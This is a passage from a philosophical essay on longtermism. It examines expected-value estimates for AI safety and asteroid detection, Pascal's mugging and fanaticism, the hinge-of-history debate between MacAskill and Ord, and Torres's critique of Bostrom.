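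Their estimate for asteroids shows how the method works. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity, and that spotting the asteroid in advance would cut that danger by 5%. Multiplying these gives about a one in 300 billion chance that finding the remaining asteroids would save humanity. The search would cost up to $1.2 billion, or 12 million gifts of $100, so each gift has about a one in 3.6 quintillion chance of saving humanity. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, $100 saves roughly 300,000 of them in expectation.

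They repeat the exercise for three population estimates. The main one is 10²⁴ future people and the low one is 10¹⁸. The restricted one, 10¹⁴, assumes a million more years on Earth with no space settlement and no digital minds. (Even that is much too high if humanity faces the kind of continuing risk that Thorstad describes.)

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, restricted estimate | Lives saved, low estimate | Lives saved, main estimate |
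|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, begun in 1996 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the main estimate, a donation to any of the other causes does millions of times more good than one spent on bed nets. On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both do less good than nets for anyone giving money now, in the asteroid case because NASA has already done the cheap part of the search. Only AI safety still does more, by a factor of 4,000, and its numbers have the least evidence behind them. Someone who distrusts estimates that depend on enormous future populations or on probabilities nobody can measure will find little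 reason in this table to stop buying nets.

The asteroid figures also have weaknesses. Toby Newberry supplied the assumptions behind them, and his *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* includes a second estimate, which assumes that asteroids could kill a great many people but could not end humanity. In that case, most of the value of detecting asteroids comes from preventing deaths in the impact and the following decades, and does not depend on the 10²⁴ future people.

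The comparison also counts only the near-term effects of nets, while for the other rows it counts benefits to everyone who might ever live. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they leave out the long-run effects of nets. They don't rule out that distributing nets is the best way to make the far future go well, though they think this unlikely. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that, in standard models of population, projects other than preventing extinction also have lasting benefits, and some do at least as much good per dollar.

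The figures apply to an extra $100 given at a time when, according to Greaves and MacAskill, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They don't show how a whole society should spend its money. Greaves and MacAskill expect each further dollar to achieve less, and they aren't sure their view would still call for big changes if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, is about this gap between small donations and society-wide spending. In their view, the standard arguments establish a minimal form of longtermism but leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

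### The mugger's offer

On the low estimate, a $100 donation to AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives. Later in the same paper, Greaves and MacAskill use exactly this probability and number of lives as their example of a gamble that looks fanatical.

The donor gives up only a fortieth of a life, while the gambler in the example lets a thousand people die. To forgo a thousand lives, she would have to divert $4 million from nets, and by the same arithmetic that would buy a one-in-25-million chance. Her choice is therefore much better than the gambler's, though still very different from ordinary charity.

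The standard illustration of what can go wrong is Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom popularized. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you something wonderful tomorrow. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. He replies that the reward will then be worth a quadrillion times what is in the wallet. He can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet, unless your belief in him shrinks at least as fast as his promises grow. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In Matthews's version, a wizard says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell.

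Carey thought it unfair to use this against MIRI. Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, and MIRI had rejected that kind of argument years earlier. But someone else who had been at the conference commented under Carey's reply that people there definitely did use the argument. Both accounts can be true, since an organisation's supporters often reason less carefully in conversation than the organisation does in its official statements.

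Refusing such offers outright is a natural response, but doing so consistently has strange consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out the problem in a 2020 paper. For example, most people would think a 99% chance of saving a million people is better than saving a thousand for certain. Lowering the chance by another hundredth of itself and multiplying the number saved by a thousand again looks like another improvement, and so does the step after that. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is down to one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last gamble is better than saving the thousand.

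To avoid that conclusion while keeping this ordinary logic of "better", you have to reject some step and say that, at that step, no increase in the prize, however vast, could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid and show that they lead to extreme caution in other cases.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by Hayden Wilkinson, raises further problems for rejecting fanaticism. Suppose you avoid fanaticism by saying that extra lives add less and less value once there have been enough of them. How much good a rescue does then depends on how many good lives there have already been, including in ancient Egypt, so a donor might need archaeological evidence to choose a charity. Wilkinson also shows that someone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes fail to prefer a gamble even though she knows she would prefer it after learning more, whatever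 she learned. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is more plausible than rejecting it.

Accepting fanaticism creates a problem that should worry longtermists in particular. If every probability above zero counts in full, then so does the chance that some religion is right about eternal bliss, and an infinite reward outweighs 10⁵² lives. A fanatic has no obvious reason to stop at AI safety. She ought to support whichever project promises the largest benefit she can't rule out, so the objection about arithmetic describes fanaticism well.

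Few people live that way. Alexander gave less than a third of his own donations to causes related to existential risk. He admitted that he couldn't justify holding back and called it "a sanity-preserving exception". People can probably manage with exceptions like that, but making one means abandoning the arithmetic at an arbitrary point.

### Which probability is small?

Longtermists often reply that the problem doesn't arise, because the probabilities they care about aren't tiny. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent, after all. But that is the chance that something terrible happens. The chance that a particular donor prevents it is a different number, and on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures it comes from three factors:

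If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, and spending $1 billion would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, then that spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing one. A $100 donation is one ten-millionth of $1 billion, so if its effect is proportional to its size, it has a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

If the risk of disaster is 5%, as surveys estimated, rather than 0.1%, the donor is fifty times more likely to make a difference, but her chance is still only one in 20 billion. Even if disaster were certain without the money, her chance would be one in a billion. A higher estimate of the danger therefore does little to answer the worry about tiny probabilities.

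Greaves and MacAskill recognize this and respond separately for societies and individuals. A society that spends $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People take much smaller chances seriously when they wear a helmet for a 35-mile bike ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals. Their closest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they concede that people may wear seat belts for other reasons. A $100 gift is a thousand times less likely to avert catastrophe than the seat belt is to prevent a death on that drive.

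The economist Rob Wiblin, whom Carey quotes, compared such gifts with volunteering for an American presidential campaign. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging the result somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, and he had never heard anybody call volunteering irrational on those grounds. It is a good comparison for large efforts, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures a donor would have to give $10 million to match even the less influential volunteer. (Their figures are meant as a lower bound, and someone who spends a whole career on AI safety may do much better.)

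A better argument for the small donor is that her gift is a share of a larger bet that looks sensible. Ten million people giving $100 each would raise the $1 billion. If they all decline because each one's own chance is one in a trillion, nobody takes a bet that most of them would want society to take. It would be odd if a good bet became a bad one simply because people divided it into shares. A mugger's offer is different because it isn't a share of any larger bet that would look sensible. This argument also largely avoids the charge of self-importance, since the donor sees herself as one of ten million.

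Tiny chances also arise in causes that don't involve future people. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates the cost of saving lives by preventing nuclear war. It takes a 40% chance of war this century and five billion deaths if one happens. It also assumes that $25 billion would remove 1% of the risk, a figure carried over from work on biological risks. That comes to $1,250 per life saved, less than it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. A donor who gives $100 would have about one chance in 60 billion of preventing the war, yet worrying about nuclear weapons isn't usually considered fanatical.

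If only the eight billion people now alive count, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on nets. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, it saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as nets. So the case for AI safety may not need astronomical numbers of future people. But it does need a roughly correct estimate of how much $1 billion can reduce the danger, and nobody has measured that.

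### Guesses and measurements

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg think longtermists cheat here by treating measured and invented numbers as the same kind of thing. A charity that hands out bed nets can point to trials that counted deaths, but the probability that $1 billion makes AI safe is someone's guess. They argue that when both go into the same calculation, the option backed by the guess comes out ahead because nothing limits how large the guess can be.

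Masrani's *Against longtermism* quotes an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which assumed one quadrillion future lives and estimated that giving $10,000 to AI safety did as much good as saving 100,000 people. The same gift to the best malaria charity would have saved about three. The 2021 version keeps the guess that $1 billion spent on AI safety buys a 0.001% cut in risk, but on its main population estimate, $10,000 saves a hundred trillion people. The estimated value of the gift rose a billionfold between drafts solely because the population estimate grew.

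Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the objection, but they reply that a number can be unreasonable even if nobody can refute it. They also consider people who would rather use a range of probabilities than a single one. They don't think any reasonable range includes probabilities low enough to make nets the better use of money, but they admit that this is less clear.

A donor who chooses nets is also guessing. If she cares equally about everyone who will ever live and still prefers nets on the restricted estimate, she is acting as if $100 has less than about one chance in four quadrillion of averting an AI catastrophe. Like the longtermist, she hasn't measured that chance. Governments also have to guess when they decide how much to spend on preventing wars, and they can't run trials first.

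Masrani's complaint is much stronger as a point about errors in the estimates. Suppose a donor looks at a hundred speculative projects, and each estimate could easily be a thousand times too high or too low. The project that comes out on top is probably one whose estimate was too high. She should therefore lower that estimate before comparing the project with nets, whose estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few times. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in the passage that Carey quotes, Wiblin agrees that longtermists should correct for it but sees no reason to abandon the calculations. How much to correct is another judgement, but making no correction is clearly wrong, and the omission is easy to overlook when multiplying by 10²⁴.

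Chugg's main concern is learning, which happens when people try things, find out they were wrong and change course. In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* he writes that focusing on the long term "destroys the means by which we make progress". If bed nets stop working, malaria deaths will rise and somebody will notice within a few years, but a donor whose gift to AI safety achieves nothing will probably never find out.

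"Destroys" goes too far, because longtermists do get some feedback. Astronomers could check the asteroid survey's progress by counting asteroids, and by 2012 they had tracked over 90% of those at least a kilometre wide. Safety researchers can test whether a technique works on current AI systems. Matthews changed his mind because he watched predictions succeed over eleven years. But this feedback is only about intermediate steps. We still can't observe whether any of this work changed humanity's fate, which is the effect longtermists multiply by the number of future people.

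### Influence that fades

Christian Tarsney models this uncertainty in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Even if someone's gift puts civilisation on a better path, there is some chance each year that an unrelated event, such as a later catastrophe, will wipe out the difference it made. The benefit lasts a thousand years on average if that chance is one in a thousand, and a million years if it is one in a million.

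How much it matters that a benefit lasts longer depends on whether civilisation grows. In Tarsney's first version, civilisation stays about the same size, so a benefit that lasts ten times longer is worth ten times as much. In his second version, it spreads through space in every direction, and the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. A benefit that lasts ten times longer is then worth something like ten thousand times as much, because the total adds up over time and so grows roughly with the fourth power of the duration.

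Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth or how quickly influence fades. When Tarsney allows for that uncertainty, the optimistic possibilities account for most of the expected value, and longtermist projects do much better than ordinary charity. He finds the case for longtermism robust for people who are happy to maximise expected value whatever the odds. But on some plausible views of the world, that advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Someone who holds one of those views and would also refuse the mugger has no good reason to prefer the longtermist gift. To persuade her, a longtermist would have to show that what people do now has a decent chance of making a lasting difference.

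## Whether people alive now are unusually influential

A newly ordained Catholic priest in Rome asked several prominent theologians for advice on writing a doctorate about the issues in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. One of them remarked that those Oxford academics "couldn't even stop Brexit" and asked why they thought they could prevent the end of the world. The priest, who shares much of Ord's concern for the future, repeated this on the Effective Altruism Forum.

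The joke raises a fair question about probability. Very few of the people who ever live can greatly influence humanity's future. Someone who concludes she is one of them may be right, but she should ask how likely that was before she looked at any evidence, and how easily she could have come to believe it if it were false. Longtermists have debated this among themselves for years, and William MacAskill made the best-known case for doubting that people alive now are unusually influential.

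### A suspicious coincidence

Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". The phrase now refers to the claim that people alive now have more influence over the long-term future than people at almost any other time. Longtermism doesn't imply this, but MacAskill noticed that longtermists tended to believe it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he guessed that many longtermists he knew saw more than a 30% chance that this is the most influential century ever. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable".

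MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good an altruist living then could expect to do by spending a given amount directly instead of investing it. He wants to help altruists decide whether to spend now or later. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a longtermist needs a good reason not to save it for her successors, and living at the hinge of history would be an excellent one.

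Suppose humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries, and one of them is the most influential. A uniform prior, which gives every century the same starting probability, puts the chance that it is this one at 1 in 10,000. Evidence multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To move the odds from 9,999 to 1 against to even, the evidence has to be about 10,000 times likelier if this is the most influential century than if it isn't.

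Evidence is rarely that strong. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". In the example, a factor of 3 raises the probability to 0.03%, and a factor of 100 to 1%.

He also suggested a way to estimate the factor for the hinge of history, which is to ask how often people who were *not* at the hinge would have had persuasive evidence that they were. If it happened in only one century out of 100, the factor is about 100. He thought this generous, given how momentous the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars must have seemed. One of his examples is Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, who urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did unify China, and the dynasty fell about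 fifteen years later.)

We believe our eyes when we see the order of a shuffled pack of cards, even though any particular order is extremely unlikely. But if someone deals the whole pack in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history should arouse the same suspicion, because faulty reasoning would so easily produce it. We notice the events around us more than distant ones. People who want the world to take extinction seriously also have a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to exaggerate the danger, and MacAskill included himself among them.

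The prior chance of being unusually influential is much lower for a person than for a century. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill considered a future in which humanity settles 0.1% of the galaxy's stars and a trillion trillion people are still to come. In that case, the prior chance that you are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row.

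He also argued from past progress. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and thought witches could summon storms. He knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, and his moral views were often appalling. If he had wanted to help the distant future, he would have done better to leave his money to us. By the same reasoning, perhaps we should leave our money to people in 2400, who will probably understand the world much better than we do.

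A longtermist who accepts all this would save money, do research and train successors, and would expect wiser people to make the important decisions after her death. Michael Plant's phrase "altruism for megalomaniacs" does not describe her.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to build similar modesty into expected-value calculations. It was a response to Pascal's mugging, where the stranger can always promise a larger reward. Hanson's idea was that only a handful of people can ever be solely responsible for what happens to a population of *N*. If you could be anyone in that population, your prior chance of being one of them is therefore roughly 1 in *N*, and the size of the population cancels out:

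10²⁴ people × a 1 in 10²⁴ chance = 1 life

10⁵² people × a 1 in 10⁵² chance = 1 life

With this leverage penalty, a larger future no longer makes an action look better, and only evidence that you have the influence can do that. Arguments based on Bostrom's population figures would be much weaker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used a character he called Pascal's Muggle to show a serious difficulty with assigning very low priors to having great influence. A stranger asks her for five dollars to save a googolplex lives (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). She refuses because her prior for having so much influence is one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky to reveal himself at the controls of the universe. She still refuses, because nothing human eyes could see would be strong enough evidence to overcome that prior. Later, a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and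 fit all the data. She rejects those too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, and people alive now could affect them all.

It is unreasonable to reject well-confirmed physics because it would make us important. A reader also objected that a bystander who overhears the stranger's offer has no influence of his own, so the penalty doesn't seem to apply to him. The bystander could then believe the stranger while the Muggle does not, even though both see the same sky.

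Yudkowsky nevertheless found no better alternative to some form of leverage penalty, and he argued that it does little to weaken ordinary concern about extinction. He supposed that 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life might depend on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of these humans is then about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but looking around the room provides enough evidence to overcome those odds, because almost nobody else in the history of the universe would see a room on early Earth. He thought that being among perhaps 10,000 people who contribute a great deal to saving the future was a small extra coincidence by comparison.

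But looking around a room shows only that you live early. It doesn't show that early people's choices determine what happens to everyone afterwards, which is what MacAskill doubted. The extra coincidence is also small only compared with 1 in 10⁶⁹, since ten thousand people out of 10¹¹ is still one in ten million.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that severe scepticism about muggers is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. But it accepts that a prior that penalises large effects would still permit some long-shot gambles. The penalty is reasonable when a stranger offers no evidence, but someone with evidence about asteroids or AI still has to assess that evidence.

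### Better odds for early generations

Ord replied beneath MacAskill's 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the uniform prior, and that this was the wrong prior to use. Some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct, or if someone gains the power to fix their values in place indefinitely (longtermists call this value lock-in), people in later centuries cannot decide humanity's future. Ord argued that early centuries should therefore start with a higher probability of being the most influential than late ones.

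Ord estimated this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you have no idea how often something happens, and it hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 in *n* + 2. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred a variant that roughly halves this. He also thought we should count lives instead of years, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% on his variant. Starting from 5%, evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 is enough to reach even odds.

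MacAskill replied that this felt like watching somebody pull a rabbit out of a hat. By the same rule, the first person ever born should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on when you start counting. A lock-in this century looks far more likely if you count from the beginning of the information age than if you count from the first mammals.

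Ord said he wouldn't use the rule for strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method, simply by assuming a long future, seemed to make extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. Another commenter said that the first year in which someone is named Steve probably comes early in the history of Steves, while the year with the most Steves could come at any time.

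I think this comparison explains most of the disagreement.

Ord asked whether something irreversible will happen soon, whereas MacAskill asked whether people now can do more good than anyone later. If humanity soon went extinct and nobody could have prevented it, the answer to Ord's question would be yes, but the extinction would not make anyone influential.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen sided with Ord but gave a different argument. MacAskill had defined the hinge as great influence now followed by an enormous future. Mogensen argued that if we knew this to be true, we could stop worrying about extinction, because the enormous future would be guaranteed. Parfit, however, had meant that humanity's survival is in doubt and depends on what we do.

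Allowing for that doubt changes the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries. The expected number of centuries is about 9,000, so a prior of 1 in 9,000 looks natural. But if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those that remain. The correct prior is

(10% × 1) + (90% × 1/10,000) = just over 10%.

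Mogensen's mathematics is right, but nearly all of that 10% comes from the case in which humanity goes extinct and nobody comes after us to be more influential. The calculation doesn't show that we could prevent that extinction. If humanity does last for 10,000 centuries, the uniform prior that this one is the most influential is still 1 in 10,000.

Mogensen's criticism of the argument from past progress is stronger. That argument assumes that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of claim MacAskill calls improbable. It is also odd to say that later people have more influence, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill avoids this problem by excluding whatever people achieve through investment. He counts recruiting more altruists as investment but changing a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen couldn't find a principle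 behind the distinction. If investment means using resources now for the sake of the distant future, everything a longtermist does is investment.

### Karnofsky's most important century

In a series of essays, Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century for humanity, because advanced AI might cause an explosion in productivity and soon afterwards let our descendants settle the galaxy. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped run Open Philanthropy. He now works on Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous AI capabilities, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

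In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky imagines readers thinking it far likelier that he has "delusions of grandeur (on behalf of all of Earth, but still)" than that he is right. He says the same thought kept him sceptical for years.

Karnofsky replies that the alternatives are strange too. A more cautious person might expect settling the galaxy to take 500 years, or even 100,000. On a chart of the galaxy's history, the difference is less than a pixel wide, so the cautious person also believes that we live in the brief period when an almost lifeless galaxy begins to fill up. A sceptic might say that the galaxy will never be settled. Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that this is true, for one reason or another, but he thinks it would take wild confidence to be nearly certain of it.

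This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't be living at an unusual time, but it gives little support to the claim about this century. A period of 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries, and any of them could be the decisive one. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Karnofsky treated the two timescales as the same "in the scheme of things", even though the difference between them was supposed to be the point.

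The same critic complained that Karnofsky never defines importance clearly enough to compare two centuries. Karnofsky puts the probability of his claim at 15–30%, but only "in one sense or another", which makes it hard to test. He acknowledges that the prior is below one in ten million, but replies that many signs suggest this century is unusual. The critic also suspected that the talk of wildness makes readers less sceptical and attracts idealistic young people who would love to be living at the most important time.

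The best of those signs is economic growth. MacAskill calculated that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would then produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore last for only a small part of a long history. He reasoned that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a period of such growth, we should put at least a 10% chance on its being within the 10,000 years around us. He considered this the strongest argument for the hinge, and it does give good reason to reject a uniform prior. But dividing 10% equally among the 100 centuries in that period gives each one 0.1%, the bottom of the range he gave in 2019.

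In *Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) saw "something romantically attractive" in the idea that the next century or two are uniquely crucial. He worried that thinking about a billion-year future could be intoxicating, particularly for people prone to grandiose fantasies, and could distract them from the needs of those around them. He didn't accuse Ord of this, and he accepted much of Ord's practical advice. He also didn't think the idea's romantic appeal settled whether it was true. His main argument was the familiar one that the danger will probably continue in later centuries, and he conceded in the comments that this might not be decisive by itself.

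A romantic idea can be true, but its appeal also makes people more likely to believe it when it is false, which matters to the calculation. If people who weren't at the hinge would have convinced themselves they were in one century out of ten, instead of one in 100, the Bayes factor drops from 100 to 10. In the example with 10,000 centuries, the probability then falls from about 1% to 0.1%. The charge of self-importance is therefore a legitimate reason to discount the evidence, though nobody knows by how much.

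Such self-doubt can also go too far. Yudkowsky objected that people who always assume they are deluding themselves can never discover that they matter, because they will dismiss any evidence as more delusion. He thought someone could be capable of saving the world and also able to tell themselves apart from crackpots.

### What changed MacAskill's mind

By 2025 MacAskill had become much less sceptical than before. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been comparing two ways of predicting the future. One assumes that broad historical trends will continue, which had made a hinge seem unlikely. The other looks at the particular causes at work and follows them even to strange conclusions. He thought people who reasoned in the second way had done better on the early spread of COVID-19, on solar power and on AI. He said he had kept track only informally and wished he had done it properly. He also said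 that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, did not share many of his new views.

An informal tally like this is weak evidence, because successes are easier to remember than failures. MacAskill's evidence about AI is better. By 2025 models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had also documented rapid growth in the computing power used for AI and in the efficiency of its algorithms. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so MacAskill concluded that the next five or ten years "really are a special time".

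MacAskill had objected that the case for thinking people alive now are unusually influential consisted of informal arguments, without data or trends to extrapolate. Both later became available, which answered that objection. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of speeding up research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To illustrate the danger, MacAskill imagined the last hundred years happening ten times faster while people think at their normal speed. The bombing of Hiroshima would come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day.

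But rapid change doesn't automatically give altruists more influence. MacAskill had argued that long-term plans work best in a stable world, because nobody can predict what they will have to survive in a fast-changing one. The evidence from AI makes it much more believable that something important will happen soon. To show that this is the best time to act, he also needs to show that people now know roughly what would help, but he told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society shared with trillions of AI beings would look like. He can reply that waiting for wiser successors is pointless if the important choices will have been made by then. That reply is much stronger if lock-in is near than if it is centuries away.

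### From a critical century to a critical person

Suppose MacAskill's newer view is right and this century will settle the long-term future. With about eight billion people alive, a person chosen at random has a one in eight million chance of being among the thousand with the most influence over the outcome. Anyone who believes she is one of them needs evidence about herself in addition to evidence about the century.

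MacAskill recognised this when he defined influence for a particular person at a particular time. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic can't use the opportunities that might make this century important, so its importance makes no difference to what he should do. MacAskill also noted that the twentieth century could have mattered more than the seventeenth overall while giving a single altruist less influence, because about five times as many people were alive.

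A head of government or the chief executive of a leading AI company can find evidence of unusual influence in the decisions she has to make. But she should still ask what would happen if she resigned. If her replacement would make nearly the same choices, she personally is not influential, even though her job is. A researcher or donor usually finds it harder to assess her influence, since she must judge whether her project will work, whether someone else would have done it anyway and whether it might do harm.

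None of this makes an ordinary person's efforts worthless by longtermist standards. If this century decides whether 10²⁴ people will live, and eight billion people share that influence equally, each person's share is more than a hundred trillion lives. But that share, like a small donation, will almost certainly not decide anything. Voters are in a similar position. The Brexit referendum was a turning point for Britain, but each voter had only one vote among more than 33 million.

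Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a much larger share than that. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) asked "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?", the singularity being a time when AI transforms the world at overwhelming speed. He wrote that AI had already changed his own life and was starting to change his company greatly. This is first-hand evidence of a critical period, though his company sells the technology. Yet Clark doesn't describe himself as being in control. He describes a race between companies and countries in which commercial and geopolitical rivalry overrides concern for the species, with no coordinated global slowdown to stop it.

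## Émile Torres's charge that longtermism excuses harm

Émile Torres used to be a longtermist. In 2017 Torres published a book defending the general idea, and later spent some months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 2021 Torres had decided that longtermism might be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, because people who accept it could come to believe that a glorious future justifies terrible harm.

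That July, Torres made the case in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, and again a few months later in *Against Longtermism*, published in the online magazine Aeon. Both essays rely heavily on quotations from Nick Bostrom. Whether the charge succeeds depends partly on what Bostrom meant and partly on whether other longtermists agree with him.

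### From potential to permission

Longtermists say that an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's potential. Torres says this potential means subduing nature, maximizing economic output, replacing humans with superior "posthumans", settling the universe and running computer simulations full of happy minds. If this future matters more than anything else, Torres argues, a disaster that doesn't endanger it hardly matters. Torres imagines a climate catastrophe that cuts the population by 75% for two thousand years, which on the cosmic view would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two. Torres also asks whether any means would be off-limits to people who believe they are protecting something so valuable.

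Bostrom's early work supports the first part of this charge. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described several kinds of existential disaster, including a "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities than ours. If people lived contentedly for the next billion years with today's technology, that would therefore count as an existential disaster. Many readers who dread extinction would be happy with that outcome.

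Avital Balwit, who worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, replied to both essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She says "potential" refers first of all to the people who could exist. If everyone on Earth discovered they were sterile, many of them would grieve, but Balwit thinks there would be a further loss, because eventually nobody would be around to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Torres answered that nobody would suffer this further loss, and that we don't mourn for Jack, an imaginary man who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't.

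Torres and longtermists disagree about an old question, whether creating happy people has value, and their disagreement is narrower than the essays' tone suggests. Torres agrees that people matter equally whenever they live, and thinks we should make sacrifices now for people who will live hundreds or thousands of years from now, but doesn't think we owe anything to people who will never exist.

Balwit also denies that longtermists share a plan for the future. She calls transhumanism, enhancing humans through technology, a fringe view among them, and says most would rather let later generations decide what to become. Haydn Belfield had conceded more to Torres in March 2021. In *Response to Torres’ “The Case Against Longtermism”*, he granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's, avoid them. That seems about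 right for the definition of potential, because Torres describes Bostrom's 2002 paper fairly well but most later longtermists less well.

### "Mere ripples"

In the same paper, Bostrom wrote the phrase that did most to make longtermists look callous. He lists disasters including Chernobyl, the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and says they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that for humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

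Bostrom was explaining why people are so badly prepared for extinction. Societies have learned from wars and epidemics by trial and error because these have happened many times, but nobody can learn from extinction that way. He then explained that he called these disasters ripples because they had made little difference to how much people suffer or flourish overall, and hadn't settled what eventually becomes of the species. Torres quoted that explanation in a short book earlier in 2021, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, but the magazine essays end the quotation at "sea of life". They also leave out Bostrom's warning, a little earlier in the paper, that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting only a decade would be "extremely horrible".

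So the passage doesn't express indifference, but it may still be historically wrong. Two paragraphs later, Bostrom calls the first atomic bomb test the first human-made existential risk. Scientists built that bomb because of the Second World War, so the war is an odd example of something that didn't affect humanity's prospects.

Torres then concludes, as Bostrom did not, that if future disasters of this size pose no direct existential risk, "we ought not to worry much about them". Balwit objects to how Torres uses another of Bostrom's lines, which calls a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". She points out that in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres replies that those words play no part in Bostrom's theory, whereas his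 rule about priorities plays a large one. This reply has some force, because a person can sincerely call two outcomes unimaginably bad and still spend every spare dollar on preventing only one of them.

Balwit's best example is Torres's quotation of the rule about priorities. Torres reports Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly limits the claim, attributing it to an argument about "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians", who maximize the expected sum of everyone's well-being. Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom had articulated, whether or not he held it. That is a normal way to criticise a philosophy paper, but a magazine reader who sees the shortened sentence will think Bostrom was giving this advice to everybody.

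### The two buttons

In the short book, Torres imagines someone sitting in front of two red buttons. The first saves a billion living people from being electrocuted. The second lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Torres says Bostrom's answer is obviously that you should push the second button, and that you would be "a grotesque moral monster" not to.

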